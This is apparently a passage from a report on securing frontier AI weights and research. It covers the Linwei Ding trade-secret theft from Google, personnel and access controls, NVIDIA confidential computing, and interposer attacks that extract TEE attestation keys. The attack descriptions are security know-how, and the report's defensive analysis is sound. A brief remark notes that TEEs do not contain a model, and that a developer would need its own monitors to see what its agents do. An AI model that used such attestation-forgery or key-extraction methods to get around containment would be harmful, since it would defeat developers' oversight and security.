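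The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* adds that Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on December 26, so he must have downloaded them after signing the statement.

On December 29, 2023, according to The Wire China, Google's security staff received a tip about Ding's activities in Beijing, where he had pitched Zhisuan to investors a month earlier. Google suspended his access, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, 19 months after the first one. Ding had a one-way ticket to Beijing for January 7, 2024. The FBI searched his home on January 6.

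Google also checked its security video, which showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days in December when Ding was in China. The colleague said Ding had asked for this so that he would appear to be at work.

### Verdict and sentence

On January 29, 2026, after an 11-day trial, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In June, Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

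On August 20 Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he reasoned that the trial had produced no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the Chinese government, or that Ding intended to give it the secrets. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria also described the theft, which Google failed to notice for 19 months, as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

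On September 1, a judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The standard range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, but the judge thought this did not fully reflect the seriousness of the theft. Ding is appealing. In October, the US imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

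### Which measures would have stopped him

An air gap around Google's training clusters would have made no difference, because Ding copied the documents on an ordinary work laptop. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) also calls for protecting research and software that could help a rival build comparable models. A wider air gap that included Google's design documents might have stopped Ding from uploading them to the internet. But every engineer who needed the documents would have had to work inside a secure room, and Ding could still have left with whatever he remembered.

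An outbound bandwidth limit would not have stopped Ding, who took almost a year to copy the files. If they averaged one megabyte, they came to about one gigabyte, which would pass through a 100 kbit/s connection in 22 hours.

A TEE doesn't protect a document once an authorised employee opens it on a screen. A list of approved destinations, like OpenAI's in 2024, might have failed too, because Ding used Google's own cloud service and the list would have had to distinguish his personal account from a work account.

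Simpler measures look more promising. Google could have blocked personal cloud accounts on work laptops, which would have left Ding to photograph thousands of pages or copy them some other slow way. It could also have searched his full upload history when it first caught him in early December. It already had the records, and the search exposed him when Google ran it three weeks later.

### Why methods are harder to isolate than weights

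A developer can keep model weights on a few guarded servers, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that methods are scattered across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that even a visible screen can reveal one. The experts they consulted rated attacks through people as highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker. Much of what Ding took concerned hardware, which their term "algorithmic insights" only partly covers, but hardware design documents leak in the same ways.

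Methods can also be very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of language model performance halved about every eight months. A rival two years behind that obtained all the missing improvements could therefore train an equally good model with about an eighth of the computing power it would otherwise need.

RAND's five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) correspond to the same five classes of attacker as its levels for weights. A developer must also protect the weights, because anyone who obtains them may be able to work out some of the methods behind them. The last column applies the levels to Ding's case.

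| Level | Main measures | Likely effect on Ding |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 and ISL2 | Basic security and common industry practice | Little, because he had legitimate access |
| ISL3 | Formal classification of data, insider-threat programmes, divided networks and supplier checks | Could have caught him if someone had reviewed his uploads |
| ISL4 and ISL5 | Isolated facilities, vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communication | Would have made both the uploads and his work in China much harder |

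RAND's SL3 is meant to withstand insiders like Ding. Google already had some ISL3-type measures, including access limits and monitoring, but they were not enough to stop him.

### Giving each person less access

From ISL2 upwards, RAND's main principle is to divide information into compartments so that fewer people know a whole method. Least access applies the same idea to computer permissions, letting employees open only what their current work requires.

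The prosecution and defence at Ding's trial disagreed about how far Google had restricted access to its trade secrets. According to the indictment, Google limited access to employees whose jobs related to them. The defence replied that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents Ding copied, and that Google labelled confidential material inconsistently. Both claims could be partly true, because Ding copied many files that prosecutors did not charge as trade secrets.

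The risk of theft grows with the number of people who can open a document. If one person in 10,000 would steal a document they could open, there would be about 16 potential thieves among 160,000 people, but a 2% chance of finding any among 200. Stricter access limits might also have reduced what Ding could take, since he worked on GPU software and three of the seven categories concerned TPUs. The limits would not have kept him from the GPU documents he needed for his job.

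Escorts also limit what one person can do. They suit visiting technicians, who might otherwise tamper with a machine while replacing a part. They are less useful for supervising an engineer who is reading a document, because the engineer is allowed to read it and the escort cannot see what the engineer memorises.

### How two-person approval fails

OpenAI and Anthropic require a second person to approve access to stored weights, and the SL5 draft requires two people for critical operations on protected models. Engineers read design documents too often to get a second person's approval each time, but a company could require approval before anyone copies hundreds of them or sends them to an outside account.

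The rule fails if both people are compromised. Two approvers, like two network barriers, protect well only if they fail independently. A thief may ask for approval from a friend or from someone who depends on the thief for a promotion, and a state that bribed or threatened one person can do the same to the second.

An honest approver can also let a thief through by approving requests out of habit. Someone who has seen a thousand legitimate requests, and whose colleagues complain about delays, may stop reading new ones. If the approver reads only one request in ten, a malicious request has a 90% chance of being approved unread.

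A colleague scanned Ding's badge for him, which shows how easily one employee can weaken a control. Bloomberg Government identifies the colleague as one of Ding's former interns. The indictment does not accuse that person of knowing about the theft. Someone willing to do Ding this favour might also have approved a file transfer for him.

Developers can reduce these risks by having the system choose an approver from another team, who has less reason to do the requester a favour. They can also send occasional fake requests that no careful person would approve, to check whether approvers are reading them.

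### The SL5 draft's personnel tiers

Thiergart and colleagues sort employees into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, by how much access they have to protected models and critical infrastructure. The main standard describes how the controls tighten from the lowest level to the highest, and a separate document defines each level.

| Control | At SenL-1 | At the highest tiers |
|---|---|---|
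| Vetting | Baseline checks | Verified interviews with the employee and their references (SenL-4 and SenL-5) |
| Monitoring | Periodic checks | Intensive monitoring of how the employee uses restricted systems |
| Obligations | A standard confidentiality agreement | Special rules for custodians and restrictions after they leave the company |
| Entry to Red Zones | Escort required | No escort at SenL-5, but two people must be present |

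The escort rule could be expensive. Work on the SL5 Network takes place in Red Zones, so a developer would have to put most of its researchers through the strictest vetting or employ many escorts.

Vetting at hiring would probably not have caught Ding, who joined Google three years before his first upload and the job offer from Rongshu. Monitoring employees after hiring had a better chance of catching him, because he presented himself to investors as the head of a Chinese company while still working at Google.

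Thiergart and colleagues consider the tiers the closest feasible private equivalent of government clearances, but they doubt that private vetting is enough against a state. A company cannot normally consult intelligence records, so it may miss a recruit whose public history looks clean. They suggest in the draft that developers may need classified government contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers. Even government vetting can miss someone whom a foreign intelligence service recruits later or coerces through relatives.

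### Objections

Intensive monitoring intrudes on many people to catch a few. If a system watches 1,000 employees, one of whom is a thief, and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will put about ten innocent people under suspicion. At ISL4 and ISL5, a developer may also restrict where researchers travel and whom they talk to, even if the researchers have done nothing wrong.

That suspicion may not fall on everyone equally. Law360's *USA v. Ding* reports that in April 2025 Judge Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country. He later rejected a defence claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* describes an earlier case in which prosecutors accused Hu, a scientist, of deceiving NASA about his ties to China.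 The judge found no evidence that he had intended to deceive the agency. Hu's lawyer blamed the case on pressure on the FBI to find Chinese espionage.

A developer could hire only citizens for sensitive work, but it would lose many capable researchers and could still hire a thief. Ding was a lawful permanent resident, and US law generally stops employers from rejecting many permanent residents for not being citizens, unless a law or government contract requires citizenship. The classified contracts that the draft suggests would make this problem harder, because the government generally gives clearances only to citizens.

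Compartments also slow research, because an engineer who cannot read about a neighbouring project may repeat its mistakes or miss a useful idea. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security at ISL4 and ISL5 to reduce productivity more than equivalent protection for weights. A developer can secure weights without changing most daily work, but protecting methods requires it to restrict what its researchers write down and discuss.

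## NVIDIA's confidential computing, from one chip to a rack

A developer that rents its cluster has little say over whom the cloud provider hires. NVIDIA's confidential computing puts a TEE on the rented GPUs to keep the provider's staff out. NVIDIA first released the technology in 2023, for one GPU at a time, and has since extended it to larger groups of chips.

### Why the GPU relies on the CPU

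The driver, a program on the host CPU, sends data and instructions to the GPU and collects the results. Anyone who can read the driver's memory can copy the data before it reaches the GPU, along with the keys that protect the connection. NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, the first generation to support confidential computing, can therefore use it only with a CPU that has its own TEE. AMD and Intel both make such CPUs.

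The CPU's TEE is a confidential virtual machine. Cloud providers use a program called a hypervisor to divide a computer into virtual machines, and the hypervisor can normally read everything in them. The CPU prevents this by encrypting a confidential virtual machine's data before it goes to main memory, using a temporary key that the hypervisor never receives.

This encryption also prevents the GPU from accessing the protected memory. In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), Gu, Stephen and colleagues worked out how the H100, a Hopper GPU, gets around this. The driver encrypts the data with a key it shares with the GPU and puts it in a staging buffer, an unprotected part of memory. The GPU fetches the data and decrypts it in its own memory. Results return the same way. The host can see the encrypted traffic in the buffer but cannot read it.

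Data inside the GPU is unencrypted, and a firewall keeps the host from accessing it. The GPU can set aside about 90% of its memory as a region that the host cannot access directly. The firewall also hides most of the control registers, which hold the GPU's settings. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the 16-megabyte register space in more than four million four-byte reads. With the protection on, 99.78% of the locations returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values. NVIDIA does not publish what each register does, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether those 1,042 are harmless.

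### From power-on to the release of a key

As Gu and colleagues reconstruct it, the H100 starts and proves itself as follows:

1. During manufacturing, NVIDIA fuses a unique secret key into the chip, where software on the host cannot read it.
2. When the GPU powers on, a small security processor checks NVIDIA's signature on its own firmware. It then checks the firmware of the processor that manages the GPU, and that processor probably checks a further one, which handles encrypted data and commands.
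3. The driver in the confidential virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret. They derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic, and counters prevent an attacker from replaying old messages.
4. A verifier program in the virtual machine asks the GPU for a report. The GPU returns 64 records with measurements of its firmware and settings, signed with an attestation key.
5. The verifier checks five certificates that link the attestation key to NVIDIA. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, since a hijacked driver could supply a false one, and asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.
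6. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed reference measurements for that driver and firmware, and compares them with the report.
7. If everything matches, the customer can switch the GPU to its ready state and send it work.

The comparison with reference measurements is necessary even after the GPU has checked the signatures, because old firmware with a known flaw still has a valid signature, and an administrator could install it on purpose. People with access to the host can also change the GPU's security settings, and the report shows whether they have.

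The owner of the weights, who may be remote, has no reason yet to trust the virtual machine that runs the verifier, so the CPU produces evidence about that machine too. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a remote service that checks the CPU's and GPU's evidence together. If both pass, the owner can release the key that decrypts the weights, usually through a program called a key broker.

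The broker must also ensure that the key goes to the machine that produced the evidence. Otherwise an attacker could forward a genuine report from a protected machine and collect the key on an unprotected one. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes how a standard from OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, prevents this. The signed evidence ties the broker's single-use number and a measurement of the program to a new encryption key specific to that launch of the program. The broker then encrypts the weights' key so that only that launch can decrypt it.

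OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers. The 91 checks in the public test suite, however, use synthetic evidence and skip the cryptographic verification of the GPU, so a developer that passes them still has to test its actual machines.

The standard also lets the owner withdraw access if conditions change, but this may only stop later releases of the key, because a program that already holds it could keep using it. The broker will release the key to an approved program even if an employee has hidden code in it that copies the weights, so the developer still needs code review and limits on outgoing data.

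### From one GPU to 72

A TEE around one GPU is of little use for frontier training, which needs thousands of GPUs. NVIDIA's protected PCIe mode for Hopper, named after the connection between the CPU and the GPUs, places eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them under one confidential virtual machine. The attestation covers both the GPUs and the switches. Gu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that NVIDIA had disabled multi-GPU support in the Hopper release current at the time, but that limit no longer applies.

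To make this mode faster, NVIDIA removed encryption from the NVLink connections between the GPUs. The firewalls should still keep host software from reading that traffic, but someone who attached probes inside the server might be able to read it. During training, the traffic can include gradients and parts of the weights.

The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs. The Rubin generation extends this protection to a rack. NVIDIA describes the Vera Rubin NVL72's 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs, and the connections between them as a single security domain. The rack needs no AMD or Intel processor because NVIDIA built confidential computing into its own Vera CPU.

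| System | Largest protected group | Connections between GPUs | CPU that provides the TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, original mode | 1 GPU | None in the group | AMD or Intel |
| Hopper, protected PCIe | 8 GPUs and 4 switches | Unencrypted | AMD or Intel |
| Blackwell HGX B200 and B300 | 8 GPUs | Encrypted | AMD or Intel |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs | Inside the protected domain | NVIDIA Vera |

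Larger groups of GPUs leave fewer boundaries for the developer to secure. A run on 10,000 GPUs would need 1,250 groups of eight but only 139 racks of 72.

Many current clusters use racks that combine Blackwell GPUs with Grace, NVIDIA's older CPU. *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a news report from the Chinese business outlet 界面新闻, says that NVIDIA extended confidential computing to these Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks in October. But an NVIDIA comparison table lists confidential computing as supported on Vera and "NA" on Grace. The news report does not explain how the racks protect data in the Grace CPU's memory. A developer would need to know this before treating such a rack as equivalent to a Vera Rubin rack, because the driver and its keys are on the CPU.

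Cloud customers may also have to wait for the rack-scale version. Google Cloud announced in October that its Vera Rubin machines would be generally available in November, according to dpa-AFX's *Google Cloud, NVIDIA To Make Vera Rubin-Powered A5X Instances Generally Available* (2026). Google said only that it planned to offer rack-scale confidential computing on its bare-metal machines. The confidential computing service it already sold ran in virtual machines with Blackwell GPUs.

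### Confidential Bare Metal

On October 21, 2026, NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal for developers that rent whole servers. "Bare metal" means the customer's operating system runs directly on the machine, without the provider's hypervisor underneath. NVIDIA says AI labs can operate and verify the environment themselves and keep the infrastructure provider "outside the trusted boundary". NVIDIA offers it alongside confidential virtual machines and confidential containers. The containers wrap individual programs in small protected virtual machines.

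The new option suits frontier developers, which often rent entire machines and want to tune the software on them. A confidential virtual machine keeps its contents secret from the hypervisor, but the provider still runs the hypervisor and decides how to divide the machine. With bare metal, the developer manages the whole software stack. 界面新闻 reports that the language model developer Cohere plans to use the option in its Model Vault service. It also reports that the cloud companies CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure, Nebius and Nscale support NVIDIA's confidential computing more generally.

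The provider still controls the building, the electricity and usually the machine controllers. In their analysis of the H100, Gu and colleagues assume that an attacker can use such a controller to change the GPU's settings. Attestation lets the developer detect an unsafe setting and withhold its keys. NVIDIA's protections do not cover denial of service, such as the provider switching the machine off.

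Confidential Bare Metal does not restrict the developer's own administrators, who now control more of the machine. It also does not keep a model contained. Code inside a TEE can open an outside connection if the network allows one, and the provider will find this harder to notice because it cannot see inside the TEE. In an incident like OpenAI's in July, the developer would have to rely on its own monitors to detect what its agents were doing.

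### What the protection costs

NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal speed with confidential computing on. The figure comes from its own inference tests, which ran Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion parameters, on a Blackwell HGX B300 machine with the protection on and off. NVIDIA tested two prompt lengths and seven loads, from 4 to 256 simultaneous requests.

| Prompt and answer length, in tokens | Smallest loss of throughput | Largest loss | Average loss |
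|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 and 1,024 | 2.0% | 7.5% | 4.9% |
| 8,192 and 1,024 | 1.0% | 3.6% | 2.8% |

Only two of the 14 combinations reached 98% of normal throughput. But the average loss was about 4%, which is modest for a service whose users would otherwise have to trust the provider.

NVIDIA attributes the loss to two causes. The GPU takes longer to receive each new piece of work because the driver has to submit it securely, and this delay matters most when the pieces are small. Encryption also slows data transfer between the CPU and the GPU. Attestation normally happens once at start-up, so it does not slow individual requests. Recent changes to two open-source programs reduce these delays. NVIDIA's tests included those changes, so a customer with older software might lose more speed.

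These results do not transfer directly to training. Training usually gives each GPU large pieces of work, so slower submission should matter less. It also reads little text relative to the amount of calculation, so the connection to the CPU may rarely limit its speed. But the GPUs have to exchange gradients after every step, often with GPUs in other racks, and a test on one machine does not include the network between machines.

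A simple estimate shows how much this could matter. If GPUs spend a fraction *f* of each step waiting for data from one another, and encryption makes those exchanges take *s* times as long, the step becomes longer by

*f* × (*s* − 1).

Suppose GPUs spend 20% of each step waiting for data exchanges. The run would take 2% longer if encryption made the exchanges 10% slower, and 20% longer if it made them take twice as long. A 90-day run on 10,000 GPUs at $2 an hour each costs $43.2 million, so these delays would add about $0.9 million and $8.6 million, respectively. Developers can hide some of the delay by letting GPUs calculate while they exchange data.

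NVIDIA removed NVLink encryption from Hopper's eight-GPU mode, which suggests that the encryption slowed the system noticeably. NVIDIA promises "near-native performance" for its supported systems, including Rubin, but adds that results depend on the workload and configuration. To measure how much confidential computing slows a training run, a developer would have to time full training steps on many racks with encryption on and off, including traffic between racks and checkpoint writes.

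### Google's and AMD's accelerators

The TPU 8tx, Google's first TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing, also relies on a CPU's TEE. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that Google paired its accelerators with AMD's Epyc processors instead of its own Axion CPU. Google has not directly explained the choice, but all the confidential virtual machines it already offers use AMD or Intel processors.

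According to AMD, the system verifies each accelerator's identity and security settings before granting it direct access to protected memory. The H100 lacks this access and must use the staging buffer. Google claims a near-zero performance penalty. AMD presents the system as suitable for inference, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but does not mention pretraining. TechRadar notes that key security details remain unpublished, so outsiders cannot yet compare the design closely with NVIDIA's.

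AMD's own accelerators offer less to compare. *Nvidia Rubin's rack-scale encryption signals a turning point for enterprise AI security* contrasts Vera Rubin with AMD's Helios rack and describes AMD as prioritizing open standards. It does not establish whether Helios can keep a customer's weights secret from the operator.

### From a protected rack to a protected run

A run on 100,000 GPUs would need about 1,400 Vera Rubin racks. NVLink does not connect one rack to another, so the gradients have to cross an ordinary network, which may belong to the cloud provider. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design that uses confidential containers. According to its AI-generated summary, the design does not cover network or storage security outside the hardware enclave. A developer using this design has to protect both separately.

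Encrypting the network traffic in software would take a lot of processing power. Each GPU in a GB300 rack has an 800-gigabit port, which can carry 100 gigabytes a second in each direction. If one CPU core can encrypt or decrypt five gigabytes a second, a port running at full speed needs 20 cores for outgoing data and 20 for incoming data. The rack's 72 ports would then need 2,880 cores, but its 36 Grace CPUs have only 2,592. Encryption hardware in the network cards would be more practical, but the developer would have to trust the cards and include them in the attestation.

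NVIDIA's BlueField Astra protects the provider and its other customers in this network from a malicious tenant. It moves control of the network cards from the host computer to a separate processor, so a bare-metal tenant cannot see or alter the network's configuration. According to NVIDIA, the network cards enforce the resulting policies in hardware. The tenant still needs encryption to protect itself from the provider, which presumably controls the separate processor.

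The protected machines should also encrypt each checkpoint before writing it to storage, because the provider's administrators can copy anything on the disks. The machines cannot use the temporary key that protects a virtual machine's memory, because that key disappears when the virtual machine shuts down. A key broker has to hold a longer-lasting key and give it to whichever approved machines restart the run. Anyone who can take keys from the broker can decrypt every checkpoint, so the broker needs protection at least as strong as the cluster's.

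Encryption also doesn't show whether a restarting run has the newest checkpoint. An administrator could replace today's file with last week's, which would still decrypt correctly, and the developer would lose a week of training. The developer can prevent this by keeping the hash and number of the latest checkpoint where the storage administrators cannot change them.

Attestation has to continue throughout a training run because machines fail, and each replacement must pass attestation before it receives any keys. If a run stopped for one minute each hour for this, it would lose 24 minutes a day, or 1.7% of its time. The developer could avoid most of that loss by attesting spare machines in advance. A failed machine may still hold weights or keys when a technician removes it. Resetting an H100 deletes its keys and wipes its memory before the host can access that memory again, but a badly damaged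 GPU might not be able to complete the reset.

The broker must also check that each device belongs in the cluster. An attestation report can prove that a GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware, but it does not show where the GPU is. An attacker could buy the same model, run the same software in a laboratory and ask to join as a replacement. The developer therefore needs a list of accepted device identities, and someone has to update it whenever a technician installs a new part. A bribed technician or administrator could try to add the attacker's machine to the list.

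If each GPU's report has 64 records, checking 10,000 GPUs means comparing 640,000 measurements, plus those for the CPUs, switches and network cards. Firmware updates make the comparison harder, because old and new versions may both be acceptable for several days. In a survey by IDC and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, 84% of respondents reported challenges validating attestation, according to *Nvidia Rubin's rack-scale encryption signals a turning point for enterprise AI security*.

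Valid reports from 10,000 devices would not prove that the devices form one closed system, because an unattested machine could be connected to the same network. To exclude such a machine, the developer has to give the keys for network traffic only to attested devices, so that the extra machine cannot read the data it receives. For a similar purpose, the SL5 draft calls for accelerators to attest to one another before they exchange data. Direct checks between every pair of 10,000 GPUs would require about 50 million exchanges. Checking each GPU through a central broker would require only 10,000 exchanges, but an attacker who took over the broker could admit any machine.

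### What customers have to take on trust

Customers cannot inspect most of the software that protects them. Gu and colleagues found that the GPU driver's kernel module was the only open-source component of the H100's confidential computing system. They pieced the rest together from experiments, patents and presentations, which sometimes conflicted. For example, NVIDIA's patents and a company presentation assign the attestation report to different processors on the chip. This difference does not affect customers, but it shows how little outsiders can establish about the design.

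The experiments also revealed information leaks. The driver encrypts its commands to the GPU but not the headers around them, and the host can find those headers by searching memory for a page that contains its own address. The number of parts in a command can reveal what kind of command it is. Gu and colleagues also timed 4,394 transfers between the CPU and the GPU's management processor and found that the largest took noticeably longer, so an observer could learn something about their size. These leaks expose patterns of activity, and none of the experiments recovered a model's weights. Gu and colleagues recommended encrypting the headers and disguising the timing, and they reported their findings to NVIDIA.

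NVIDIA holds most of the trusted roles. It makes the chip, fuses the identity key into it, signs the firmware and issues the certificates. It also runs the services that supply reference measurements, report revoked certificates and check attestations remotely. A customer can run its own verifier, but the verifier still depends on NVIDIA's certificates and reference values. If a government forced NVIDIA to sign malicious firmware, or a thief signed it with a stolen NVIDIA key, a GPU could accept it as genuine.

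A developer can reduce this risk by keeping its own list of approved firmware hashes and refusing any version it has not tested. A secretly signed version would then fail the check, if the chip measured it correctly. The developer still could not read the approved firmware's source code, so it could not rule out a flaw or backdoor present from the start.

An air gap makes attestation harder because the H100's verifier normally contacts NVIDIA's online services. A disconnected cluster would need imported copies of the reference measurements and the list of revoked certificates. If these copies were updated once a month, the cluster could trust a certificate for almost a month after NVIDIA had revoked it.

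The design also assumes limits on what an attacker can do with physical access. NVIDIA's threat model includes someone who taps the PCIe connection between the CPU and the GPU, so the H100 encrypts that traffic. It excludes someone who opens the GPU's package and probes the wires between the processor and its memory, an attack that Gu and colleagues describe as highly impractical. The H100 therefore does not encrypt its own memory, and an attacker who succeeded in probing those wires could read the weights directly.

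Help Net Security notes that researchers have documented physical attacks on confidential computing chips. An attacker with a stolen signing key might not need to open the GPU. They could pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one, and the broker would send it the key that decrypts the weights.

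## Physical attacks on trusted hardware

In autumn 2025, university researchers published three attacks that take keys or data from protected server processors. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot and lets an attacker watch or redirect traffic between the processor and memory. Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025) puts the cost of the first two, Battering RAM and WireTap, at $50 to $1,000.

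The attacks target the CPU features that NVIDIA's confidential computing has mostly relied on. Intel's SGX protects single programs, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines.

| Attack | Researchers | Equipment | Memory type | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven, University of Birmingham | About $50 | DDR4 | Broke SGX and SEV-SNP; on SGX, could read and write protected memory |
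| WireTap | Georgia Tech, Purdue | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | Extracted keys from SGX, including attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue, van Schaik LLC | Under $1,000 | DDR5 (newer) | Extracted Intel attestation keys and broke SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP |

Attacks of this kind used to be expensive. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) traces a common cost estimate of about $170,000 to *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues). Chuang, Seto and colleagues built their own interposer from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron. The equipment now fits within the $1,000 budget of amateurs, RAND's weakest class of attacker, but they would still have to get into the data centre.

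According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), TEE.fail takes three minutes but requires both physical access to the hardware and control of the operating system's kernel, so neither a technician without an administrator password nor a remote administrator could carry it out alone.

### Why encrypted memory leaked

Server CPUs encrypt the data they send to memory so that someone tapping the connection learns very little. But *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that this encryption is deterministic. The ciphertext depends only on the key, the memory address and the original data, so a program that writes the same value to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext both times.

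An attacker who knows the program can use these repetitions to build a dictionary of ciphertexts and the values they stand for. TEE.fail applied this to the Intel software that signs attestation keys. To produce a signature, the software uses the digits of a secret number to look up entries in a small table. Chuang and colleagues recognised the entries from their ciphertexts and recovered the signing key from a single signature.

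Battering RAM exploits a different gap. The processor cannot reliably verify that memory has returned the right data. The interposer maps two addresses to the same physical location, and the attacker reaches protected data through the unprotected address. The same team's BadRAM attack did something similar in 2024 with equipment that SecurityWeek prices at $10. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, according to KU Leuven, but Battering RAM's interposer evades the checks that run at startup.

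Designers accepted these weaknesses to protect more memory. The older version of SGX, for personal computers, varied the encryption with every write and could detect replaced data, but it supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory. The server version was meant to support a terabyte.

The older approach is hard to scale because the processor needs a counter for each block of memory to vary the encryption. A terabyte contains about 15.6 billion blocks of 64 bytes, so eight-byte counters would occupy roughly 125 gigabytes. The processor must also stop an attacker from restoring old counters, which requires more checks and reads each time a program uses memory.

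### What a thief can do with an attestation key

A thief can use a stolen attestation key to collect other people's secrets, even though the key doesn't encrypt them, because verifiers release secrets to any machine with a convincing report. On Intel's processors, a provisioning key in each machine certifies the keys that sign its reports, and Intel certifies the provisioning key. Chuang and colleagues extracted a provisioning key and created their own signing keys. They could then sign any SGX or TDX report, including one that falsely presented an unprotected computer as secure.

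The attacked machines had the status "UpToDate", which means fully trusted in Intel's attestation system. A verifier that required the latest updates would therefore have accepted the forged reports.

Researchers defeated GPU attestation without extracting a key from an NVIDIA GPU. They obtained a genuine report from a GPU in another computer and presented it as coming from their own, with a forged CPU report to support it. Two applications, one a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE.

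Forging the CPU's signature could also expose a developer's weights. The standard from OPAQUE ties the weights' key to one launch of an approved program, but it relies on the CPU's signature to prove that tie. A thief who can forge the signature can substitute their own encryption key, and the key broker would then encrypt the weights' key for the thief. The thief would still need the encrypted weights file and a connection to the broker, so network isolation remains useful when attestation fails.

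Sharing keys between machines makes the theft of one key more damaging. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret Network, a blockchain whose machines all hold the same master key inside SGX. By extracting one machine's private key, they could obtain the master key and read the whole network's confidential data. A training cluster that gave all its servers one long-lived key for checkpoints would have the same weakness.

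On AMD's processors, TEE.fail extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, but not the processor's own attestation key. In May 2026, another team obtained the seed from which an AMD EPYC Milan chip derives its attestation keys, without using an interposer. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how the team ran its own code on the chip's security processor and then exploited a flaw in the controller for the chip's permanently stored secrets. If the keys for newer firmware come from the same seed, as the title implies, an attacker who has the seed can still derive valid keys after a firmware update. Physical security will not stop the attack either, because it uses only software.

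### The manufacturers' position

Intel replied that Battering RAM and WireTap were outside the protection its memory encryption offers, as it had stated in a 2021 paper. It did not plan to list them in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) extends that position to the newer attack, which affects its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

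NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who open the GPU's package. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. The GPU also relies on the CPU's TEE, so a customer who buys NVIDIA's protection with an Intel or AMD processor accepts the CPU maker's exclusions as well. Chuang and colleagues tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 systems, so their results do not show whether NVIDIA's own Vera CPU has the same weakness.

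The manufacturers had disclosed these limits, but many customers ignored them when building their systems. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a valid attestation report, wherever their computer is, and so rely on the hardware to resist attacks by its owner. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) blames exaggerated promises and misconceptions among the companies that use TEEs.

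### Tenants, technicians and rival states

The manufacturers had in mind a developer that rents machines from a large cloud company. For that developer, the TEE still makes theft much harder for remote administrators, provided the processor has no software flaw like Milan's. But the developer has to trust the provider to guard the machines and to keep the people who handle hardware from also controlling the operating system.

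*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is reasonable to trust a cloud provider not to tamper with its servers, because a provider caught doing so would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain. This seems right for ordinary business data. The argument is less reassuring for a frontier model, since a government might order the provider to cooperate in secret, and a bribed employee does not bear the company's losses.

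A developer that owns its cluster has to worry that its own technicians could install an interposer. They open servers legitimately, and in a large cluster they may do so every day. An interposer is visible, so a second person who inspects each repair has a fair chance of noticing it. Attestation will not reveal it, because the measurements cover firmware, software and settings, and the interposer changes none of them.

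Tamper-evident seals help only if somebody checks them. If guards inspect the seals once a week, a thief who takes three minutes to steal a key could have almost seven days to use it before anyone notices. An enclosure can instead erase its keys as soon as someone opens it, and banks use small devices that do this. If the enclosure held a liquid-cooled rack that needs frequent repairs, the developer would have to set up the keys again after each authorised opening, and attackers would have a new target in whoever can authorise an opening. The SL5 draft calls for tamper protection inside the accelerator, which would leave technicians free to replace other parts.

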